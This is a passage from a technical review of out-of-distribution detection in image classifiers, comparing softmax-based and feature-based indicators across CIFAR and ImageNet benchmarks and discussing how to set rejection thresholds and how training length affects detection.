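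*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the theorem to inputs in which only one value becomes extreme. If V has no zero entries in the final region, MP and entropy settle at fixed values. If the logits also respond differently to the extreme value, the confidence approaches 100%. The uncertainty scores of an ensemble, a group of networks with combined predictions, settle at fixed values too. This version matters for tables of medical measurements, where one reading may be far out of range while the others are normal.

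The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply directly to images. Pearce and colleagues make this their main reply and question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD. In a plot with two input dimensions, magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to create an outlier, so softmax confidence looks hopeless. A network with only two input dimensions also has no patterns to extract, so the filtering that Pearce and colleagues credit with weakening OOD features can't occur.

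Limiting pixel values doesn't completely remove the problem. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the images back to the valid range, every network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Multiplying uniformly random pixel values by 8.1 and clipping them sets about 88% to the maximum, so the nearest natural equivalent is a badly overexposed photograph.

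They also searched for confident inputs near smoothed noise images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 82.5% on the original noise to practically 100% on the altered noise, and the AUROC fell from 82.7% to 3.5%. A search can therefore find confident regions among valid images too. Pearce and colleagues exclude such deliberately constructed inputs from their claims.

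Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a drift in the opposite direction for inputs not constructed to fool the network. They tested networks on eight datasets with changes such as rotation, noise and a switch from photographs to sketches. As the changed inputs became easier for a separate model to tell from the training data, the predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced a weaker signal, and a smaller share of it lay in the main directions of the next layer's weights, so the biases largely determined the output.

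In the classifier above, this corresponds to moving from (3, 0) towards (0.5, 0), not towards (9, 0). It doesn't contradict the theorem, since Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits inputs to a length of at most 1. They report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Their trend also concerns averages over whole datasets, so some individual inputs can still land at site 3 or inside a class.

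### The region where an indicator works

Pearce and colleagues make the question of where OOD inputs must land precise with what they call the valid OOD region. For an indicator g and a tolerance ε, it is the set of feature vectors u with

P(g(u) > g(u_ID)) > 1 − ε

where u_ID is the feature vector of a random training input. With ε = 0.05, an OOD input in this region has a higher indicator value than at least 95% of the training inputs.

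Suppose 95% of the training inputs of the three-class classifier have an MP below 0.01. The valid region for MP is then a strip reaching about 1.3 units to either side of each boundary, with a wider area in the middle where the strips meet. Along a class direction, the region includes feature vectors shorter than about 1.8. The strips don't widen further out, so they cover about a fifth of a circle of radius 6 around the origin but only about 1% of a circle of radius 100. For a density model fitted to the training features, the valid region is everything outside the class clusters, so it includes (9, 0).

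Pearce and colleagues used this difference to find out why softmax scores fail. They distinguish three causes:

- Saturation, where the top probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and can no longer rank the inputs. This would happen to (9, 0) in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the entropy usually prevents it.
- Extrapolation, where OOD features lie outside the clusters but in a region of high confidence. They count the effect of ambiguous ID inputs here too.
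- Overlap, where OOD and training inputs have the same features.

They attribute any improvement from rescaling the logits to saturation. The average losses mentioned earlier, 4.2 points for extrapolation and 7.4 for overlap, conceal large differences between the training sets:

| ID data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density model | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
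| Clothing | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density model's AUROC leaves 10.7 points. Its caption names saturation as the main cause, although the table puts saturation at zero for all these networks.)

Overlap is the larger cause on average and for the three sets of colour photographs, but extrapolation is the larger cause for the two simple greyscale sets, which are the easiest tasks. With the EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet, the density model had an AUROC of practically 100%, so overlap can explain almost nothing there, but those test sets were also easier.

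An experiment by Hein and colleagues supports the diagnosis for photographs. They retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most confident images near them. Its average confidence on altered noise fell from 100% to 11%, and its AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. But its AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 85%, so removing confident predictions around noise did not improve detection of images that closely resemble the training data.

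### Why features overlap

A classifier can discard information that doesn't help it separate its own classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training sets from a single domain, such as chest X-rays. The paper splits an input into class features and domain features that are independent of each other. The domain features show that the image is an X-ray, which doesn't help with diagnosis because every training image is one. A representation that keeps everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible then contains no information about the domain.

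The theorem describes an ideal amount of compression, which ordinary cross-entropy training may not reach. Still, a network trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look very different from medical images. Starting with a broadly trained network doesn't necessarily prevent this problem. Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that when such a network continued training on a single domain, its features occupied fewer and fewer dimensions and FPR95 rose overall.

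The 2025 paper also tested a pretrained network without further training, using distances to the nearest training features. This network accepted 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain. The paper proposes checking the domain with the pretrained network and the class with the specialised one. Someone who has only the specialised network can't recover domain information that its features no longer contain.

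### The wrong-questions objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude from such failures that the whole approach is misconceived. A score based on features measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a score based on probabilities measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs never had to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so the features it computes for an aeroplane may resemble those of a cat.

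The simplest examples use CIFAR-10 classes. When a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. A distance score fitted to the training features had an AUROC of 53.7%. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

ID inputs can cause the opposite error. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their label is justified. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with pictures of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC of the softmax scores was about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three sets of OOD images, MP accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images (FPR95), compared with 95% for random guessing.

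To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new ones. Even with features from the largest network they tried, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest OOD set. A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find, so their claim that this shortfall is irreducible for every method that uses the features is too strong. In the three-class example, no straight line separates a ring of OOD inputs from a class cluster inside it, but distance to the centre does.

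A second obstacle they identify is that, even when the features do differ, nobody can tell which feature directions to use without OOD examples. Keeping only the directions that best separated ID from OOD images improved a distance score by more than ten AUROC points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

Estimating the ID density perfectly wouldn't settle the matter either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is e^(2x − 2), so x = −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the ID distribution than under the OOD distribution. Yet 1/p_ID(x) is high there, because −3 is rare among ID inputs. This can happen when OOD inputs aren't uniform.

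Some of the evidence from Li and colleagues is less damaging than the rest. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, at the usual threshold. SNLI takes its sentences from image captions but has the same task and the same three labels, so if the model labels the examples correctly, its operator wants it to accept them. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change in its inputs or cope with it.

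*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to Li and colleagues, though it presents its work as complementary. It shows that a faulty test can produce results that look like the failures they describe. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far below chance. The test counted memos as OOD, but the classifier had trained on them, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. Retraining the classifier without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

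This doesn't answer the objection to the indicators. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets for the same mistake, and the check flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, which Balachandran considers hard rather than faulty. In 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs between 87% and 100%, using measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off. Detectors fitted only to ID data did not match it. As with Li and colleagues' feature directions, the information was present, but finding it required examples of OOD inputs.

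## How well the indicators separate inputs, and how to set a threshold

An operator who has only the network must pick an indicator without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. To measure how much this choice matters, Begon and Geurts compared 18 sample-free indicators on three types of network (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet and DenseNet), with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the ID data. They trained each CIFAR network three times from different random starts, and used one publicly released network of each type for ImageNet.

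### The 2021 comparison

The OOD inputs for all networks were Gaussian noise, photographs of house numbers, handwritten digits, greyscale pictures of clothing, and scenes from LSUN. The CIFAR networks were also tested on Tiny ImageNet, and the ImageNet networks on the two CIFAR datasets. Begon and Geurts resized images to fit each network's input, enlarging CIFAR images to seven times their width and height for the ImageNet networks. They acknowledge that resizing can leave traces that make OOD images easier to detect.

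They also fitted a linear classifier to the indicators, using half of the ID and OOD images, and tested it on the other half. This supervised result indicates how much more one can get from the same indicators with examples of the exact OOD inputs. Here are the AUROCs for some of the tests:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: noise | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50: Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet: Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50: LSUN scenes | ImageNet, ResNet-50: CIFAR-10 |
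|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 89.3 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 75.7 | 81.6 |
| H | 89.1 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| T1000 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| ODIN | 91.4 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 87.7 |
| NORM | 54.0 | 80.2 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 49.0 |
| PROJ | 85.5 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| ANG | 91.8 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
| ANG++ | 99.9 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
| Supervised | 100.0 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 85.2 | 99.1 |

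With the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, all the indicators except NORM are within three points of each other on Tiny ImageNet. Retraining the network changed some of them by about two points, so the choice among them hardly matters. The supervised classifier, which uses OOD examples, gained only another two points. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 80.3% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly below ANG's 81.3%.

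ANG did best on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was 94.7%, ten points above T1000's. This fits the earlier observation that OOD features in this network are almost as long as ID features but point in different directions. ANG++ was excellent on noise and, with ImageNet as the ID data, on enlarged CIFAR pictures. The LSUN scenes were the only large photographs among the OOD images for ImageNet. On these scenes, with the ResNet-50, ANG++ had a slightly lower AUROC than MP, and ODIN did best.

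NORM averages 53.96% on noise over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 33.02 points, so at least one run must have scored below 35% and at least one above 73%. The same architecture, trained on the same data, therefore gave noise images shorter features than ID images in one run and longer ones in another. An operator with a single released network can't tell which case applies.

Begon and Geurts also ranked the methods on each OOD set, from 1 for the highest AUROC to 20 for the lowest. The 20 include the supervised classifier, which nearly always came first, and a summed indicator, 1C-Sum, which the section on adding up the indicators explains. This table averages the ranks over the OOD sets and the three networks:

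| Average rank | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| H | 9.5 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| T1000 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| ODIN | 8.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| NORM | 15.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| ACT | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| PROJ | 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| ANG | 7.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| ANG++ | 9.8 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| 1C-Sum | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

No indicator is best in every case. ODIN and ANG++ lead on ImageNet, while PROJ, ANG and ACT are nearly tied on CIFAR-10. The averages also hide differences between networks. For example, ANG's rank on CIFAR-10 was 4.5 with the DenseNet and 9.0 with the Wide ResNet. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between indicators, and they depend on which OOD sets are included, though Begon and Geurts consider the main trends stable. On their poster, they conclude that the best indicator depends mostly on the OOD inputs and only a little on the architecture.

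Seven of the 18 indicators came from the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers, which most modern image networks contain, shift and scale each channel of an intermediate image using a mean and a standard deviation recorded from the ID data during training. After this step, the channels of an ID input should have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so departures from these values can indicate that an input is OOD. With the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the indicator based on channel means had an AUROC of 100% on noise but 34.2% on Tiny ImageNet, where OOD pictures tended to have more typical statistics than ID pictures. Versions that used only the pixel statistics of the input recognised greyscale digits (98.6% for one of them) but not noise (7.9%). Results also depended on the classifier: the indicator based on standard deviations had 96.5% on house numbers with the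 CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 4.6% with the CIFAR-100 one. These indicators detect large differences in colour and contrast, but they are useless or misleading when OOD photographs resemble the training data.

### Similar classes and the classifier's own mistakes

In most of these tests, the OOD images differ from the ID images in style as well as in content. To test the effect of new classes alone, Begon and Geurts trained a ResNet-50 on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other half as OOD inputs. With aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer as the ID classes, the AUROC was 77.8% for MP and 77.2% for T1000. When they swapped the halves, the AUROC was 87.6% for MP and 88.0% for T1000.

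For the thesis, Begon repeated the test and added a split between animals and vehicles:

| ID classes | OOD classes | MP | T1000 | ANG | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer | Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 78.4% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 83.0% |
| Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | Aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer | 85.3% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 87.6% |
| Six animals | Four vehicles | 88.2% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
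| Four vehicles | Six animals | 88.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 94.9% |

MP and T1000 score almost the same in the first two rows. Their scores differ by less than the gap of over two points between the paper's and the thesis's results for the second row. T1000 does better only when the OOD classes are of a completely different kind.

In the mixed halves, the choice of which half to train on matters more than the choice of indicator. Detecting dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks is seven points harder than the reverse task, although both classifiers are about 96% to 97% accurate. Begon doesn't identify the cause. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences, because the animal classifier is the least accurate of the four, at 93.2%, yet it detects vehicles much better than either mixed classifier detects the classes it wasn't trained on.

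In another test, Begon and Geurts used the indicators to find the classifier's own mistakes on ID images. (The paper describes these as training images, although its purpose was to explain which ID images get rejected at test time.) These are the AUROCs for separating wrongly from correctly classified images:

| Indicator | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
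| MP | 93.1% | 92.6% | 86.5% |
| H | 93.1% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| ANG | 90.7% | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| T1000 | 89.0% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| ODIN | 85.6% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| NORM | 74.8% | 50.4% | 52.2% |

T1000 scores lower than MP and H because it largely ignores how close the second-highest class score is to the highest. Begon and Geurts attribute ODIN's lower scores to its change to the input, which they say reduces the network's confidence. This is another sign that they may have reversed the direction of that change.

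An operator may be happy to reject a misclassified ID image. When Begon and Geurts counted these images as correct rejections, as well as the OOD images, MP's average AUROC rose by 2.6 points for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and by 8.0 points on CIFAR-100. T1000's rose by 1.7 and 5.1 points. This barely changed the order of the indicators on CIFAR-10, because the network makes few mistakes there, but it brought MP's average rank close to T1000's on CIFAR-100. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels therefore has more reason to use MP than the OOD results alone suggest.

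### Standings on current benchmarks

Later comparisons use OOD images that detectors are less likely to identify by accident. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 detection methods on common datasets and divided the OOD images into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The paper removed Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlap with CIFAR classes. It also excluded the shrunken Tiny ImageNet and LSUN pictures on which ODIN made some of its largest gains, because visible artefacts make them trivial to detect.

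With a thousand varied ID classes, it is hard to define nearness by content. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the OOD sets by how hard existing detectors found them. Lower scores on the near sets are thus partly a matter of definition. Their AUROCs were:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
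| MP at a fitted temperature | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| Nearest training features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

(ASH alters the network's activations before computing the logits. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network a ResNet-50.)

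With ImageNet, the best method beats MP by more than ten points on far OOD images but by only about two on near ones. The largest logit and the energy score beat MP by over four points on the far images and are practically level with it on the near ones. On CIFAR-100, the division into near and far didn't match the difficulty, as MP scored 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

The ranking also changes with the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the energy score had the lowest FPR95 on a MobileNetV3, followed by the largest logit, with MP far behind, while the largest logit alone did best on the Swin Transformer. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers over ResNets, although the transformers were about five points more accurate on ImageNet. ASH, which did best on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the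 transformers. MP, ODIN, the energy score and the largest logit remain standard points of comparison, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) both include them.

The OpenOOD comparison supports several findings from 2021. No single method is best on every dataset. The largest logit, which ranks inputs as T1000 does, still beats MP on clearly different images but loses its advantage on similar ones, as in the half-of-CIFAR-10 test. ODIN still isn't worth its extra computation on CIFAR-10. The warning about feature length also still applies, since GradNorm, which multiplies feature length by a confidence factor, is close to chance on CIFAR-10 but beats MP, the largest logit and energy on clearly different images with ImageNet.

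ODIN did not keep its lead on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues tested it. They tuned it on held-out ID and OOD images, but it only matched the largest logit on far OOD images and did worse on near ones. Both groups used PyTorch's released ResNet-50 and reported accuracies of 76.15% and 76.18%, so the different results must come mainly from the OOD images and from how each group ran ODIN.

The high ranks of ANG++ on ImageNet remain uncertain. The OpenOOD comparison doesn't include it, and in 2021 those ranks came mostly from tests on noise, greyscale pictures and enlarged small images. Its results on the LSUN scenes suggest that its lead would be much smaller on full-sized photographs.

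Reviews of newer benchmarks agree that similar classes are the main obstacle. *BootOOD* notes that methods applied to an already trained classifier often stop improving when OOD images resemble the ID classes. Yang and colleagues say the standard benchmarks overlook specialised classifiers, such as those for medical images or industrial inspection, because CIFAR and ImageNet contain a wide variety of pictures. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an indicator will work for a network trained on chest X-rays. The training recipe can also matter, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies its effect across many recipes.

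Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors reject familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. They added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the ID test images. MP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near OOD sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far ones, and most other methods lost more than ten points on the near sets. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure because a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But the classifier's accuracy was also lower on the extended ID set, at 54.4% compared with 76.2% on the original. Since MP is good at finding the classifier's mistakes, some of its additional rejections probably prevented wrong labels.

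### Adding up the indicators

Begon and Geurts responded to the lack of a winner by adding the indicators together. Their values have very different ranges, so each needs rescaling first. The natural way is to subtract its mean over ID inputs and divide by its standard deviation, but this requires ID data. Begon and Geurts used images of uniform random noise instead:

1C-Sum(x) = Σ_i (g_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

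Here g_i is an indicator, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over the noise images. The sum contains 14 indicators. It leaves out ODIN because it takes extra computation, and the three indicators based on pixel statistics because they would dominate the sum. Each noise image contains thousands of independent pixel values, so the mean and spread of those values are almost the same in every image, and σ_i would be tiny for these three indicators.

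Subtracting μ_i shifts the sum by the same amount for every input, so only dividing by σ_i affects the ranking. If one indicator has a standard deviation of 0.01 on noise and another 0.1, a change of 0.05 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Each indicator's weight therefore depends on how much it varies between noise images, which need not reflect how well it detects OOD inputs. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the sum for a typical ID image was −138.5, or about ten noise standard deviations below the noise mean per indicator, so the scale is far from what ID data would give.

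Three of the terms, T1000, ACT and PROJ, rank inputs almost identically, so their common signal counts about three times. To check the overlap among indicators, Begon and Geurts used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of indicators that capture the most variation. One combination captured half of the variance, but capturing 95% took about half of the combinations, so the indicators do differ in useful ways.

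Despite the crude weights, 1C-Sum had an average rank between 4.2 and 6.0 in all nine combinations of network and ID data. It was the best sample-free method in five of them, while ANG, ANG++ or ODIN ranked higher in the other four. With the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was at least 88.9% on every OOD set, a higher minimum than any other sample-free indicator had.

Some indicators beat 1C-Sum by a wide margin in Begon and Geurts's detailed results, although they write that none ever does. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, 1C-Sum had an AUROC of 61.8% on LSUN scenes, compared with 80.4% for ODIN and 75.7% for MP. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it had 83.8% on the same scenes, compared with 91.9% for ANG. The batch normalisation indicators probably caused much of these gaps, since they score the scenes as more familiar than ID images. In the original half-of-CIFAR-10 test, leaving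 them out raised the sum's AUROC from 71.3% to 76.2% in one direction and from 84.3% to 87.7% in the other. But in the thesis, Begon found that leaving them out lowered the AUROC by about one point for the split between animals and vehicles.

The sum is therefore a reasonable choice when OOD inputs may include noise, faulty images or pictures of a completely different kind. When the OOD inputs are likely to be photographs similar to the training data, the sum works better without the batch normalisation terms, but even then it did no better than MP in the half-of-CIFAR-10 tests.

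### Why a bounded range doesn't give a threshold

To reject anything, the operator must choose a threshold t. This seems easier for MP, H, T1000 and the angles than for PROJ or NORM, because their possible values have known limits. One could, for example, put the threshold halfway to the upper limit. The percentiles that Begon and Geurts published for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 show what would happen:

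| Indicator | Halfway value | Middle half of CIFAR-10 test images | Middle half of Tiny ImageNet | Share of Tiny ImageNet rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 0.45 | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.014 to 0.339 | Under 25% |
| H | 1.15 | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0.123 to 1.233 | 25% to 50% |
| ANG | 0.5 | 0.267 to 0.391 | 0.479 to 0.657 | 50% to 75% |
| ANG++ | 0.5 | 0.231 to 0.319 | 0.361 to 0.477 | Under 25% |
| T1000 | 0.45 | 0.898 to 0.899 | 0.899 to 0.899 | All, along with every ID image |

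The same rule is lenient for MP, fairly good for ANG, and makes no sense for T1000. For this DenseNet, an MP threshold of 0.01 would reject more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and accept more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 ones, but the definition of MP gives no reason to choose that value.

A threshold chosen on one network doesn't transfer safely to another either. In the distributions Begon and Geurts plotted, 1C-Sum goes down to roughly −200 for the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and to around −1,200 for the one trained on ImageNet. They leave open whether thresholds could transfer between networks in some other way. They suggest using MP or H when accepting an OOD input is much worse than rejecting an ID input, because both give OOD inputs near-zero values less often than ID inputs.

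### Setting the threshold from unlabelled inputs

The missing information starts to become available once the classifier is in use, because an indicator value can be computed for every input, even if its source is unknown.

If OOD inputs are rare, the operator can use these values alone to control how many ID inputs the detector rejects. Suppose the operator sets t so that the detector accepts 95% of all incoming inputs, and at most 1% of them are OOD. If the detector rejects every OOD input, it accepts 0.95/0.99, or 96.0%, of the ID inputs. If it accepts every OOD input, it accepts (0.95 − 0.01)/0.99, or 94.9%, of the ID inputs. The true figure lies between the two. The operator needs only an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs, and the ID inputs must remain similar over time. This method doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

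Begon and Geurts suggest setting the threshold from a good guess of the share of inputs that are OOD. If the guess is 5%, the detector rejects the 5% of inputs with the highest values. When the guess is exactly right, the detector rejects as many inputs as there are OOD inputs, so the number of false alarms equals the number of OOD inputs it misses. A wrong guess causes errors even with a perfect indicator. For example, if only 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, rejecting 50 means rejecting at least 40 ID inputs.

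Their second suggestion requires no guess. If the OOD inputs come from a stable source and their indicator values lie far from the ID values, the operator can choose the threshold that splits all the values into two groups with the smallest variance within the groups. This works best when both groups are large. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution and 1% of inputs are OOD, all with the same value. That value must be about nine ID standard deviations above the ID mean before this split separates the OOD inputs. If it is closer, the split runs through the middle of the ID inputs. For ANG on the DenseNet, a typical Tiny ImageNet picture is only about three standard deviations away from the ID mean.

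Begon's thesis adds two options that use substitute images. If the operator knows what kind of OOD input to expect but has no examples, the operator can use other images that should lie between the ID inputs and the expected OOD inputs, so that a threshold that rejects the substitutes also rejects the real ones. This assumption is demanding because the operator has to judge closeness as the network's features measure it, and the experiments above show how much that closeness varies.

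The other option is to use the network itself to generate images that resemble the ID data, with methods developed for copying a network's knowledge without its training set. The threshold is then a high percentile of the indicator on these images. If the generator searches for images that the network classifies confidently, their MP will be lower than that of real ID images, so the threshold will reject too many real images.

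*Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses incoming inputs to improve both the detector and its threshold. It treats them as a mixture of ID inputs and an unknown share of OOD inputs, and updates the detector as more arrive. This adapts the detector to the OOD inputs that occur in the application. But the method starts from a detector trained on ID data and needs ID samples at each update, so an operator who has lost the training data can't use it without modifying it.

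### Setting the threshold from labelled inputs

Begon and Geurts expect a few labelled inputs to be enough to set the threshold t for a single indicator, because there is only one number to choose. Suppose a person identifies 19 ID inputs and the operator sets t to the highest of their indicator values. A new ID input is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding t. This is an average over possible sets of 19, and there is a 14% chance (0.9 to the power 19) that a particular set will lead the detector to reject more than 10% of later ID inputs. With 199 labelled ID inputs and t at the tenth-highest value, the average is still 5%, but the chance of rejecting more than 10% is below 1%.

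Measuring how many OOD inputs get through takes longer. If 1% of inputs are OOD, 1,000 labelled inputs contain only about ten of them. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the classifier's own mistakes in place of OOD examples. It finds the threshold that best separates correctly from wrongly classified ID images in a held-out set and applies it to OOD detection. In all its tests, this threshold was stricter than the best one for the actual OOD images, so it rejected more than necessary. The experiments used a confidence value that the network learned to output during training. The approach requires labelled ID images, and with a sample-free indicator it also depends on how well the indicator finds mistakes, so it suits MP or H better than NORM.

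The operator can also set the threshold using labels from the people who already review rejected inputs. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) has an expert label every input the detector flags and uses the labels to update the threshold. The operator specifies α, the largest share of OOD inputs that may go undetected, and the system looks for the threshold that sends the fewest ID inputs to the expert while staying within this limit. The method works with any indicator, including the sample-free ones.

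*ASAT* (2025) also updates the indicator, and guarantees the limit throughout deployment. The guarantee has to allow for the inputs chosen for labelling not being a random sample, and for the choice depending on earlier thresholds. It assumes that the experts' labels are correct and that the OOD inputs keep coming from the same distribution. A new kind of camera fault would break the second assumption. *ASAT* proposes watching for such a change and restarting when one occurs.

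Experts may not have time to examine every flagged input. *CHILD* (2026), which considers a clinical setting, therefore requests labels for at most a share ρ of the inputs, or 100 of 10,000 if ρ is 1%. Physicians give a diagnosis or judge whether an image falls within the system's intended use, and the system uses its list of classes to convert the answer into ID or OOD. Physicians therefore don't need to know the network's training classes. The experiments used the datasets' existing labels in place of physicians' answers, so they don't measure how often real answers would be wrong or missing.

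## Whether training closer to the optimum improves detection

If the indicators work because training brings the loss gradients of familiar inputs close to zero, they should work better as training brings those gradients closer to zero. Begon and Geurts tested this by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and computing the indicators each time accuracy on the training images reached a chosen level.

### Pausing the training

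These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over three random starts, with the accuracy on test images in the top row:

| Accuracy on training images | 75% | 85% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 77.2% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| House numbers, MP | 80.2% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| House numbers, T1000 | 82.7% | 94.7% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 93.1% |
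| House numbers, NORM | 85.6% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 94.6% | 85.5% |
| House numbers, ANG | 75.1% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, T1000 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, NORM | 74.8% | 80.7% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Handwritten digits, T1000 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Handwritten digits, NORM | 76.2% | 88.8% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 92.3% |

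The prediction holds only until training accuracy reaches about 97.5%. From then to the end of training, test accuracy rises by another 0.6 points, but T1000 drops four points on house numbers and NORM drops twelve. On handwritten digits, most indicators stay steady, although NORM eventually drops there too.

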